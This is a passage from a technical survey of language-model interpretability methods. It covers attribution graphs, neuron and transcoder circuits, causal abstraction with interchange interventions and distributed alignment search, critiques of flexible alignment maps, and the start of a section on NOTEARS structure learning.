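Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum of the weights of all routes from $s$ to $t$, along the residual stream and through attention heads, that do not pass through another feature. If $a_s=4$ and $w_{s\to t}=0.5$, then $s$ contributes 2 to the input of $t$. If two other nodes contribute 1.5 and −0.5, the total input is 3, and $t$ activates if 3 is above its threshold. Setting $s$ to zero in the local replacement model would reduce that input by 2 if nothing else changed.

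Every arrow runs from an earlier layer to a later one, and none runs to an earlier token position. The graph is therefore acyclic without an added constraint, for the same reason that the computation graph of a single forward pass is acyclic.

### How the 18-layer model writes "DAG"

The 18-layer model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three main paths lead to this output, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features for its initial in the right position, such as "say D_" or "say _A". These contribute to a "say DAG" feature and also directly raise the score of "DAG". Other features detect that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N has already been written.

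"National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which the method holds fixed.

Most of the named nodes in this account are groups of features. For example, three features respond to the word "Digital", each in different contexts or with different capitalisation. The researchers merged them into what they call a supernode because only the initial D matters here.

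To test the graph, they reversed the sign of every activation in one group and ran the original model with attention still fixed. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. The "say DA_" group weakened when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicts. Suppressing "say _A" had little effect until they multiplied its activation by −5 instead of −1. They attribute this partly to the group having only one feature, while "say D_" has six.

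### Adding up every path

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each one influences the output along all paths. They replace the arrow weights with their absolute values and scale them so that the arrows into each node sum to one. In the resulting matrix $A$, rows stand for targets and columns for sources, the reverse of the convention used earlier. The influence matrix is

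$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I.$$

As before, $A^k$ covers the paths with $k$ arrows, so $B$ covers paths of every length.

The sum looks infinite but stops because each arrow leads to a later layer. The CLT for the 18-layer model has 17 layers of features, since the model's first layer has no MLP. The longest possible path starts at a token, visits one feature in each of the 17 layers and ends at an output, which takes 18 arrows. Hence $A^{19}=0$, and

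$$(I-A)(I+A+A^2+\cdots+A^{18})=I-A^{19}=I.$$

The second bracket is therefore the inverse of $I-A$, and subtracting $I$ from it leaves $B$. If the graph had a cycle, the sum would have infinitely many terms and might not converge. For example, if two nodes received all their input from each other, influence would pass back and forth between them without weakening, and $I-A$ would have no inverse.

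A small example with invented numbers shows what $B$ measures. Suppose "say D_" receives all its input from the token "Digital", while "say DAG" receives 0.6 of its input from "say D_" and 0.4 from an error term. The output receives 0.5 from "say DAG", 0.3 from "say D_" and 0.2 directly from the token. The token's influence on the output is

$$0.2+(1\times0.3)+(1\times0.6\times0.5)=0.8,$$

and the error term's influence is $0.4\times0.5=0.2$.

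Because $B$ ignores signs, it ranks importance but doesn't predict the size of an effect. Two strong paths with opposite signs both raise the influence score even if they cancel completely, like the weights 6 and −6 in the earlier four-node example.

The pruning algorithm keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for 80% of the total influence on the output. It then scores each remaining arrow by multiplying its strength by the influence of its target, and keeps the highest-scoring arrows, which together make up 98% of the total score. With these default thresholds, a graph typically loses about 90% of its nodes and 99.8% of its arrows.

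The researchers use two scores to measure how much of the computation the features cover. The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error terms, which is 0.8 in the small example. The completeness score looks only at the direct inputs to each node, giving more weight to influential nodes. A path with one error along the way can therefore still earn partial credit. On "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

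| Features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs cover direct inputs about equally well, but the CLT graph covers far more of the full route from prompt to answer. A likely reason is that its paths have fewer steps, so errors can enter at fewer points.

A graph that a person can read covers less. For another acronym prompt, completeness fell as the researchers pruned more heavily, with the missing nodes counting as errors:

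| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

### Checking the graph against the original model

Ameisen and colleagues disabled each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how downstream features changed in the original model. The Spearman correlation between influence in the graph and the measured effects was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so 1 would mean that the graph put the effects in exactly the right order.

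That result is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers point out that an intervention with fixed attention almost has to confirm a direct arrow, because the arrow's weight comes from the same linear calculation. The indirect cases, in which $s$ changes $t$ and $t$ then changes something else, are the informative ones, but the 0.72 combines both kinds.

A harder test compared how the local replacement model and the original respond to the same disturbance. One layer after the disturbance, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. The graph is therefore more reliable for a short step than for a long chain, although a graph is more useful than a list of important features because it shows long chains.

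An attribution graph of Haiku adding 36 and 59 reveals two paths, but predictions based on it are not always right. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other works out the last digit from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9". Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path weakened, the size estimate survived, and Haiku answered 98, as expected if it had found the last digit by adding 9 to itself. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92.

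The last-digit path needs an intermediate node for pairs like "6 + 9" because a feature that adds separate contributions from each digit can't detect a sum such as 5 in one step. A feature activates when its total input passes a threshold. Suppose a feature received one contribution from each digit and activated on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs on those two problems add up to the same total as its inputs on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since both totals contain the same four contributions. The feature must then also activate on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

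### What the graph leaves out

The graphs' biggest omission is why the model attends to particular tokens. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it also followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

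An attribution graph would explain the name task from the previous section poorly. The S-Inhibition Heads reduce other heads' attention to "John", and fixing the attention patterns hides that effect. The graph could show "Mary" in the prompt raising the score of "Mary" as the answer, but miss most of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found.

Error terms can also hide an important part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

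The graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. To explain why it invents a fact about someone, a researcher needs to know why those features stayed inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the made-up "Michael Batkin", but this method requires already having a hypothesis.

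Each graph also holds for only one prompt, because its weights include that prompt's attention patterns. One part of the weight is the same everywhere: the inner product between what one feature writes to the residual stream and what another reads from it. But millions of features share the residual stream, so many pairs have a large weight although they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter these out by rescaling each weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$:

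$$V_{ij}^{\mathrm{TWERA}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many texts. More of the top connections then made sense. The rescaling also discards real inhibition, though, because a feature that always switches another off is never active at the same time as it.

Graphs of the same mechanism could even have different nodes, because the active features can change from prompt to prompt. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve.

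Finally, the CLT may compute its predictions differently from the MLPs it imitates. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect reconstruction on the training data would not rule this out. The most direct remedy is to leave the MLPs in place and use their neurons as nodes.

### Neurons instead of learned features

Neurons are already part of the model and need no extra training, while training a CLT takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU. They chose learned features because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, and neurons did worse in their tests. But Arora and colleagues point out that in those tests, Ameisen and colleagues dropped all neurons below a threshold and never ran the same tracing method on neurons.

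Arora and colleagues did so on Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons had often used the MLP's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons. Using the neurons before that mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. With RelP, the attribution method described earlier, neuron circuits for verb agreement were about as small and faithful as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features.

They then repeated a case that Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had traced with a CLT, a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups by hand: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those from the CLT, although the model and the type of node differ. Scaling up or reversing five of the groups changed the answer in the expected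 way. Suppressing "Texas", for example, produced the capitals of other states. Doing the same to the "state" group did not change the top answer. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, suggest that the two kinds of graph agree because many transcoder features are copies of neurons. They examined 13 public transcoders and counted a feature as a copy if its input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. Copies accounted for about half of all feature activations in late layers but were far less common in early layers.

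The features that aren't copies seem to reflect the original MLP poorly. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input, for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder and the copies alone each scored about 0.3, while the remaining features alone scored about 0.05. They also trained transcoders twice from different random starting points. Of a million features, only about 22,000 recurred in the second run. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

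These findings come from transcoders that each imitate one layer, and they may not hold for CLTs. In a preliminary look at two small CLTs, the features that used their cross-layer connections most were the least similar to neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a sign that the connections don't reflect the original model, but two small CLTs are not much evidence.

Transcoders have some advantages over neurons. They reconstruct the MLP's output more accurately and have features for rare two-word phrases. When the researchers searched for a unit that detects a given phrase, the text that most strongly activated the transcoder feature contained the phrase 76% of the time, compared with almost never for neurons. For a prompt about the Russian word for "red", Gemma used three neurons that each had several meanings, while the transcoder had a feature just for red. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski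 kept only the strongest neurons and trained a linear correction for the output, this predicted the original model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did. Much of what the transcoders reconstruct may therefore not matter for the model's behaviour.

Whether a neuron has several meanings also depends on whether one looks at its inputs or its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a Llama neuron that activates for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Those inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron raises the score of "John". Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented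 related concepts. The output matters more for a causal graph, because the arrows leaving a node represent the effects of the neuron's output.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a much broader claim. It estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, again treating each sign as its own unit. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and notes that the numbers depend on what counts as a single job and how many weak activations one includes.

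*I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, points out that the 90% isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that a 2023 project led by Cammarata at OpenAI could interpret, although some commentators compared the two. The 2023 figure is for GPT-2 XL, and on a sample of 500 neurons from that model Cammarata now gets about 70%, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. That is still a large improvement, but part of it may come from a looser standard. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

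Nanda also doubts that understanding some of what each neuron does will ever guarantee a complete picture, since neurons may do something unexpected in combination. We can study those combinations with a causal graph, so readable nodes make the graph easier to build but can't replace it. Anthropic's interpretability team has become less focused on complete decomposition. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a shift over the past year towards work that could help with AI safety within 6 to 18 months.

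The evidence so far favours using neurons as the default nodes, and learned features for concepts that no neuron represents cleanly. Using neurons removes the worry that the graph describes parts of a different network. But the graph still omits how the model computes its attention patterns, because RelP also holds those patterns fixed when it calculates the arrows.

### Labelling and grouping nodes automatically

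A graph with hundreds of neurons is still unreadable without labels, and labels are easy to get wrong. Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automated ones, but they made mistakes even when labelling features for addition. They mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5 when they relied on example texts. They could correct the label because they could test the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers, but a feature related to refusal can't be tested on every relevant input.

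A language model wrote the descriptions that Arora and colleagues used. For each neuron, Choi and colleagues (2024) had generated 20 candidate descriptions and kept the one that let a second model best predict the neuron's activations. These descriptions cover only what activates a neuron, and the one for the "John" neuron doesn't mention John.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents that run experiments on a neuron before describing it. The researchers traced which other neurons drive it and which use its output, then grouped its activations by the role they play. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had one role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, and similar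 passages that don't activate the neuron would better test whether the description is precise.

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether descriptions could replace the neurons. They disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a language model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. For a causal graph, this is a better test than predicting when a neuron activates, because it checks whether the description is enough to reproduce the neuron's effect on the rest of the network.

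Grouping is less advanced. Ameisen and colleagues tried to form supernodes automatically by clustering features with similar outputs or similar arrows, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Arora and colleagues list grouping and the need for better descriptions as the main obstacles to reading neuron circuits. They report that ADAG, their automated follow-up, largely addresses both.

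An automated method must also either allow or prevent cycles in the grouped graph. A group can include nodes from several layers, so two groups can each feed the other, as features for Copenhagen and Denmark do in one graph that Ameisen and colleagues made with ordinary transcoders. The original graph remains acyclic, but the proof that the influence sum ends after finitely many terms does not apply to a grouped graph with cycles.

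## Testing and training a network against a causal model written by people

In causal abstraction, a person first writes a small causal model of how the task might be solved, then checks whether parts of the network play the role of the model's variables. Circuit searches and attribution graphs instead start from the network and leave a person to work out what its parts do. Geiger, Icard, Potts and colleagues developed causal abstraction for neural networks, using definitions by Beckers and Halpern (2019).

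The nodes are concepts someone chose in advance, and the arrows are a hypothesis. The graph is usually acyclic because people write it as a procedure with ordered steps.

### An interchange intervention on a sum

Suppose a network adds three integers $x$, $y$ and $z$. We hypothesize that it first computes $S = x + y$ and then outputs $S + z$. An interchange intervention tests whether a chosen group of neurons holds $S$, using two inputs called the base and the source. Let the base be (2, 3, 4), which sums to 9, and the source (6, 1, 9), which sums to 16.

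1. In the causal model, $S$ is 7 on the source. Set $S$ to 7 while running the model on the base. The output is $7 + 4 = 11$.
2. Run the network on the base, but patch in the chosen neurons' activations from its run on the source.
3. Check whether the network outputs 11.

Neither input has 11 as its correct answer, so the network can't pass by solving one of the two problems. Other hypotheses about the neurons also predict different outputs:

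| What the chosen neurons hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 11 |
| $x$ only | 13 |
| $y + z$ | 12 |
| the whole sum | 16 |
| nothing the network uses | 9 |

This is activation patching with a precise prediction of the output. It also tests whether $x$ affects the output only through $S$, as in the causal model. If the base's $x$ affected the output by another route, the output would probably not be 11.

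The test can't show whether the network has already added $x$ and $y$ at that point. If the chosen neurons hold 6 and 1 separately and a later layer adds them, the swap still gives 11.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs for which the network and the causal model give the same output after corresponding swaps:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[N(b;\,h_S\leftarrow h_S(s))=A(b;\,S\leftarrow S(s))\big].$$

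Here $N$ is the network, $A$ the causal model, $h_S$ the activations assigned to $S$, and $D$ the set of pairs. The bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise. If they match on 930 of 1,000 pairs, the IIA is 0.93.

The choice of pairs affects what a score means. A source of (5, 0, 1) has $S = 5$, like the base, so the causal model predicts that the base's answer stays at 9, and neurons with no effect on the answer would pass the test. In a yes-or-no task, guessing scores about 50%. The swaps also cover only values of $S$ that real inputs produce, so even a perfect score doesn't show what happens at other values.

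*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in the network each variable is represented. A constructive causal abstraction specifies this by dividing the network's variables into non-overlapping blocks, one for each variable in the causal model and one for leftovers, and giving a rule for reading each causal variable's value from its block. If a causal variable is the sum of 6 and 1, for example, its block may hold the two numbers separately, because the rule can add them.

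### Distributed alignment search

A variable may not have neurons of its own. For example, a network could spread $S$ and $z$ over the same two neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.8S + 0.6z, \qquad h_2 = -0.6S + 0.8z.$$

The base then gives $(6.4, 0.2)$ and the source $(11, 3)$. If the later layers compute $1.4h_1 + 0.2h_2$, which equals $S + z$, the network gets both sums right. But swapping $h_1$ alone gives 15.44, and swapping $h_2$ alone gives 9.56. Testing one neuron at a time would wrongly suggest that the network doesn't use $S$.

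The value of $S$ lies along the direction $u = (0.8, -0.6)$, since $u \cdot h = S$. Swapping only the part of the activation along $u$ gives

$$h' = h_b + \big(u\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,u = (6.4, 0.2) + 2\,(0.8, -0.6) = (8, -1),$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations. The output is now $1.4 \times 8 - 0.2 = 11$, as predicted.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2024), learns such directions by gradient descent. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of directions, $k$. DAS leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts a rotation $R$ of the layer's activation space. For each pair, it swaps the first $k$ rotated coordinates and rotates back. It minimises

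$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_N\big(A(b;\,S\leftarrow S(s)) \,\big|\, b,\ \mathrm{swap}_R(s)\big),$$

which is small when the network gives a high probability to the answer that the causal model predicts. Because training chooses the rotation to produce those answers, the researcher has to measure IIA on pairs that training did not use.

### Alpaca and the price range

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the method to let gradient descent choose the number of directions too, and called the result Boundless DAS. They applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that follows written instructions. The task was to say whether an amount of money lies between two stated prices. Alpaca could do this without further training, and the researchers compared four accounts of how:

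| Candidate | What its inner variables represent |
|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the amount is above the lower price |
| Left and right boundary | that check, and whether the amount is below the upper price |
| Midpoint distance | how far the amount is from the middle of the range |
| Bracket identity | the price range itself |

If the candidate with two checks is correct, combining check results from two questions whose answers are both no can make Alpaca say yes. For example, the base question could be whether $6 is between $2 and $4, and the source question whether $1 is between $5 and $8. The base passes the lower check because $6 is more than $2, and the source passes the upper check because $1 is less than $8. Replacing the base's upper check result with the source's should therefore make Alpaca say yes.

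The two candidates built on boundary checks fitted Alpaca much better than the other two. These two candidates are compatible because the first is a coarser version of the second. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca solves the task with two true-or-false variables, and found that the alignment persisted when they changed the inputs and instructions.

The two poor fits make the two good ones more convincing, because the search was equally flexible in every case. Still, the experiment can only rank candidates that someone thought to write down. For a task with no obvious procedure, such as deciding whether a request is harmful, it's unclear what those candidates should be.

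### Turning the test into a training loss

DAS keeps the network fixed and looks for the variable. Interchange intervention training (IIT) fixes the variable's location and changes the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022). In a typical form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{x}\mathrm{CE}\big(N_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\lambda\sum_{(b,s)}\mathrm{CE}\big(N_\theta(b;\,h_S\leftarrow h_S(s)),\;A(b;\,S\leftarrow S(s))\big).$$

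CE is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the target answer. The first term trains the network on the ordinary task, the second trains it to respond to swaps as the causal model does, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If the network gives 11 a probability of 0.2 after the swap in the earlier example, that pair adds 1.61 to the second sum, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. The same weights produce and use the saved activation, so training can change both how the network computes $S$ and how it uses $S$.

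The researchers tried IIT on three tasks. In one, a picture contains four handwritten digits, and the top left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. Another is to follow commands in a grid world, and the third is to judge whether one sentence follows from another when both contain words like "every" and "some". IIT did better than data augmentation and multi-task training on all three, and the networks it trained matched the causal models more closely.

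Multi-task training also teaches a network to predict extra targets, such as the inner variables. That can make a variable decodable without making the network use it, as in the earlier example of refusal. IIT directly penalises a network for not using the variable, because it requires the answer to change when the variable does.

If the swap loss is zero on every pair, the causal model is an abstraction of the network for those inputs and swaps. But much of the network can remain unexplained. Suppose two neurons outside the block for $S$ both hold a copy of $x$, and the output adds their difference:

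$$O = S + z + (T_1 - T_2), \qquad T_1 = T_2 = x.$$

The copies cancel in every ordinary run and in every swap of $S$, so the loss is zero. But setting $T_1$ to another value still changes the answer, through an arrow that the causal model doesn't have. InterpBench trains with a stricter version of IIT, which includes a penalty on outside parts for this reason. A later section covers another option, building a graph of concepts into the network itself.

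### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS looks for variables with a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* examines what happens when the map from activations to variables can be any invertible function. It proves that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
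- Different inputs never produce the same activations in a layer. The paper proves that this holds with probability 1 for transformers with random initial weights, ignoring rounding.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would make the network give it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
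- The network solves the task.

The proof makes the map work like a lookup table. It gives every activation vector from an ordinary run a code whose coordinates each identify the input on their own. In the sum example, the base might get the code (0.17, 0.52) and the source (0.42, 0.88). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (0.42, 0.52), which no ordinary run produces. This mixed code identifies both inputs, so it determines the causal model's answer, 11.

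The map can translate the mixed code back into any unused activation vector that makes the network output 11. The third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists, and continuity guarantees that there are enough of them for each mixed code to have its own. The network then appears to have computed $S$ and added $z$, but only because of how the map was built. The same construction would work for any other algorithm that solves the task.

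A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that training can find it, so the paper also reports experiments. In one task, a network receives four vectors and must decide whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. A small three-layer network solved this with over 99% accuracy. With rotations, IIA for the two equality checks dropped sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network no longer holds them separately there. With a flexible nonlinear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the drop was partly due to using rotations. The nonlinear map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

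The mapping network did fail on one algorithm, which keeps an exact copy of the first vector. With 1.28 million training examples, IIA stayed near 50%, even on the training data. With only 1,000 examples, it exceeded 99% on the training data. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but that map was apparently too complex for the mapping network to learn from the full dataset.

The researchers then tested the name task from the earlier section on GPT-2 on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The causal model had one true-or-false variable for the order of the names, that is, whether the first or second person in the sentence is the one giving. The nonlinear map reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. It also aligned the causal model with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which can't do the task.

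The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training. The IIA of rotations followed the model's progress more closely.

The training and test sentences in these experiments used the same names. When the researchers tested on names the map had not seen in training, even complex maps failed on the random network. On the trained 410-million-parameter model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and rotations did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore revealed the spurious match without restricting which maps were allowed. This supports a narrower conclusion than the theorem might suggest, because a nonlinear map can be informative if it generalises beyond the items it could have memorised.

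### Does it help to restrict the map?

The usual reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, on the view that networks represent concepts as directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats the choice of map as part of the question of what counts as implementing an algorithm. It notes that neuroscientists also commonly use linear maps between brain activity and computational models, though some find them too permissive and others too restrictive. Researchers have found nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks, but as of August 2025 Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable represented nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model. If they are right that there are no known cases, allowing only linear maps excludes few known representations.

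But it does not rule out false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions into an apparent causal variable. Its simplest example is a hypothetical language model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. The paper pairs this with a made-up causal model that no competent language model follows, in which the subject's gender determines the verb, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are".

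A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, as in the formula for $h'$ above. A general invertible linear map can read along one direction, $r$, and write along another, $w$:

$$h' = h_b + \big(r\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,w, \qquad r\cdot w = 1.$$

Suppose $r$ separates subjects by gender, with masculine at −1 and feminine at +1. Let $v$ be a perpendicular direction that controls the verb, which is plural when the state is above +1 along $v$. All the sentences have singular subjects and sit at −3 along $v$. Let $w = r + 3v$. Swapping from a feminine source into a masculine base adds $2w$, which moves the state from −3 to +3 along $v$. The verb becomes plural, as the false causal model predicts, even though the network never uses gender to choose a verb.

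Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs, another steers the output, and the inputs in each class are close enough that swapping them doesn't change the output. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions.

They found these false variables, which they call parasite features, with maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each map rotates the whole activation, then applies an arbitrary invertible linear function to just two coordinates. In Pythia 1B, this let the subject's gender control the verb's number. In Llama 3.1 8B, it let a sentence's topic control whether the model judged its sentiment positive. Swapping the topic between food and entertainment made the target judgement 37 times as likely relative to the other one, although the adjectives stayed the same.

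The most worrying case involves a hypothesis from the MIB benchmark that researchers had taken seriously: models add two-digit numbers using a variable for whether to carry a one. The variable is true for $27 + 64 = 91$, where the units add up to more than 9, and false for $18 + 11 = 29$. Putting the second problem's value into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

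Sutter and colleagues then tested whether the same kind of map could make the carry change the answer by a number other than 10. It could for every number from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. Llama is very unlikely to have a variable that subtracts 3 when there is nothing to carry, so success with 10 is little evidence that it has the proposed variable.

Removing the two directions found with the map lowered Llama's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. The drop is tiny, but backup mechanisms like those in GPT-2 could hide a larger role for the two directions. Llama may also represent the carry nonlinearly. The experiment therefore undermines the evidence for this carry variable but does not show that Llama has no carry variable.

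Sutter and colleagues also moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional plane and recorded the output. In the carry and gender tasks, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. For ordinary subject–verb agreement, which the model does perform, the two directions could align, and each input already lay in the region for its answer.

Perpendicular directions are a warning sign, but researchers disagree about what makes a swap illegitimate. Makelov and colleagues (2024) described an illusion in which a swap combines a direction that the rest of the network ignores with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that genuine variables can also overlap with ignored directions. In a network that computes the sum, suppose one neuron holds $S$, another holds $z$, and the next layer adds them. Raising one and lowering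 the other by the same amount has no effect, so the network ignores that direction. The neuron for $S$ partly overlaps with it, but swapping that neuron is still a sensible test.

Controls with false variables avoid much of this dispute. If a map can make the carry subtract 3, it is too flexible to show that the carry subtracts 10, whatever directions it uses. The evidence for a variable is much stronger when the same kind of map fails on false variables and random networks but works on names or numbers that were not used to fit it. Rotations are a reasonable place to start, but they need these checks too.

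### Comparing networks without writing the algorithm

Sun and Toneva point out that agreement with a proposed algorithm is necessary but not sufficient for a network to implement it. They also note that proposing candidate algorithms for complex tasks is largely guesswork. Their method instead tests whether two networks use the same algorithm, without anyone having to specify it.

For each network, they make variants by changing parts that don't appear to matter for the task. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. If the two networks use the same algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half of the time. If they use different algorithms, it should nearly always be closer. A score called congruity converts this into a scale from 0 to 1:

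$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|,$$

where $s$ counts how often the variant was closer in $n$ rounds of two comparisons each. With ten rounds, $s = 10$ gives 1 and $s = 20$ gives 0.

On the six algorithms for recognising a rearranged list, congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between the sorting algorithms and the two that look for duplicates. On the name task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

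A researcher could therefore study a small Pythia model and have some reason to expect the same algorithm in a larger one. The method still relies on the disputed assumption about representations, because it measures similarity by how well a linear map turns one network's activations into the other's. It also requires an accurate circuit for each network to determine which parts are safe to change.

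### Causal models with cycles

All the causal models tested above are acyclic. The usual procedure for an interchange intervention computes each variable after its parents, which is impossible in a loop. The proof in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also relies on this order, and the paper leaves cyclic models to future work.

The framework itself allows cycles. Geiger and colleagues include deterministic cyclic models, and Beckers and Halpern also include models with noise. Instead of computing variables in order, one looks for values that satisfy all the rules at once. Let $\mathrm{Solve}(M^I)$ be the set of all such solutions for a model $M$ under an intervention $I$. A high-level model $H$ matches a low-level model $L$ exactly if

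$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L^{I})\big)=\mathrm{Solve}\big(H^{\omega(I)}\big)$$

for every intervention being studied, where $\tau$ translates states of $L$ into states of $H$ and $\omega$ does the same for interventions.

A loop can have several solutions or none. If $A$ and $B$ are true-or-false variables with the rules $A := B$ and $B := A$, they can both be true or both be false. With $A := B$ and $B := \text{not } A$, no values satisfy both rules. Setting $A$ by intervention removes its rule and leaves exactly one solution in each case.

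A single forward pass with a fixed input always has exactly one solution, so a cyclic model can match it exactly only if that model also has exactly one solution under every intervention studied. Requiring an acyclic graph is convenient for this kind of test but stricter than necessary.

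## Formulas that keep a learned graph free of cycles: NOTEARS and DAGMA

In the graphs so far, each arrow's direction came from the network's architecture or from a person's hypothesis. Someone who has only data on some variables must infer which variables to connect and which way each arrow points. Statisticians developed methods for this problem long before anyone applied them to neural networks, and most of these methods look for a DAG.

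The records form a table $X$ with $n$ rows, one for each observation, and $d$ columns, one for each variable. In a linear structural model with adjacency matrix $W$, the product $XW$ predicts each variable from its parents. Zheng and colleagues score a candidate matrix by

$$F(W)=\frac{1}{2n}\|X-XW\|_F^2+\lambda\|W\|_1.$$

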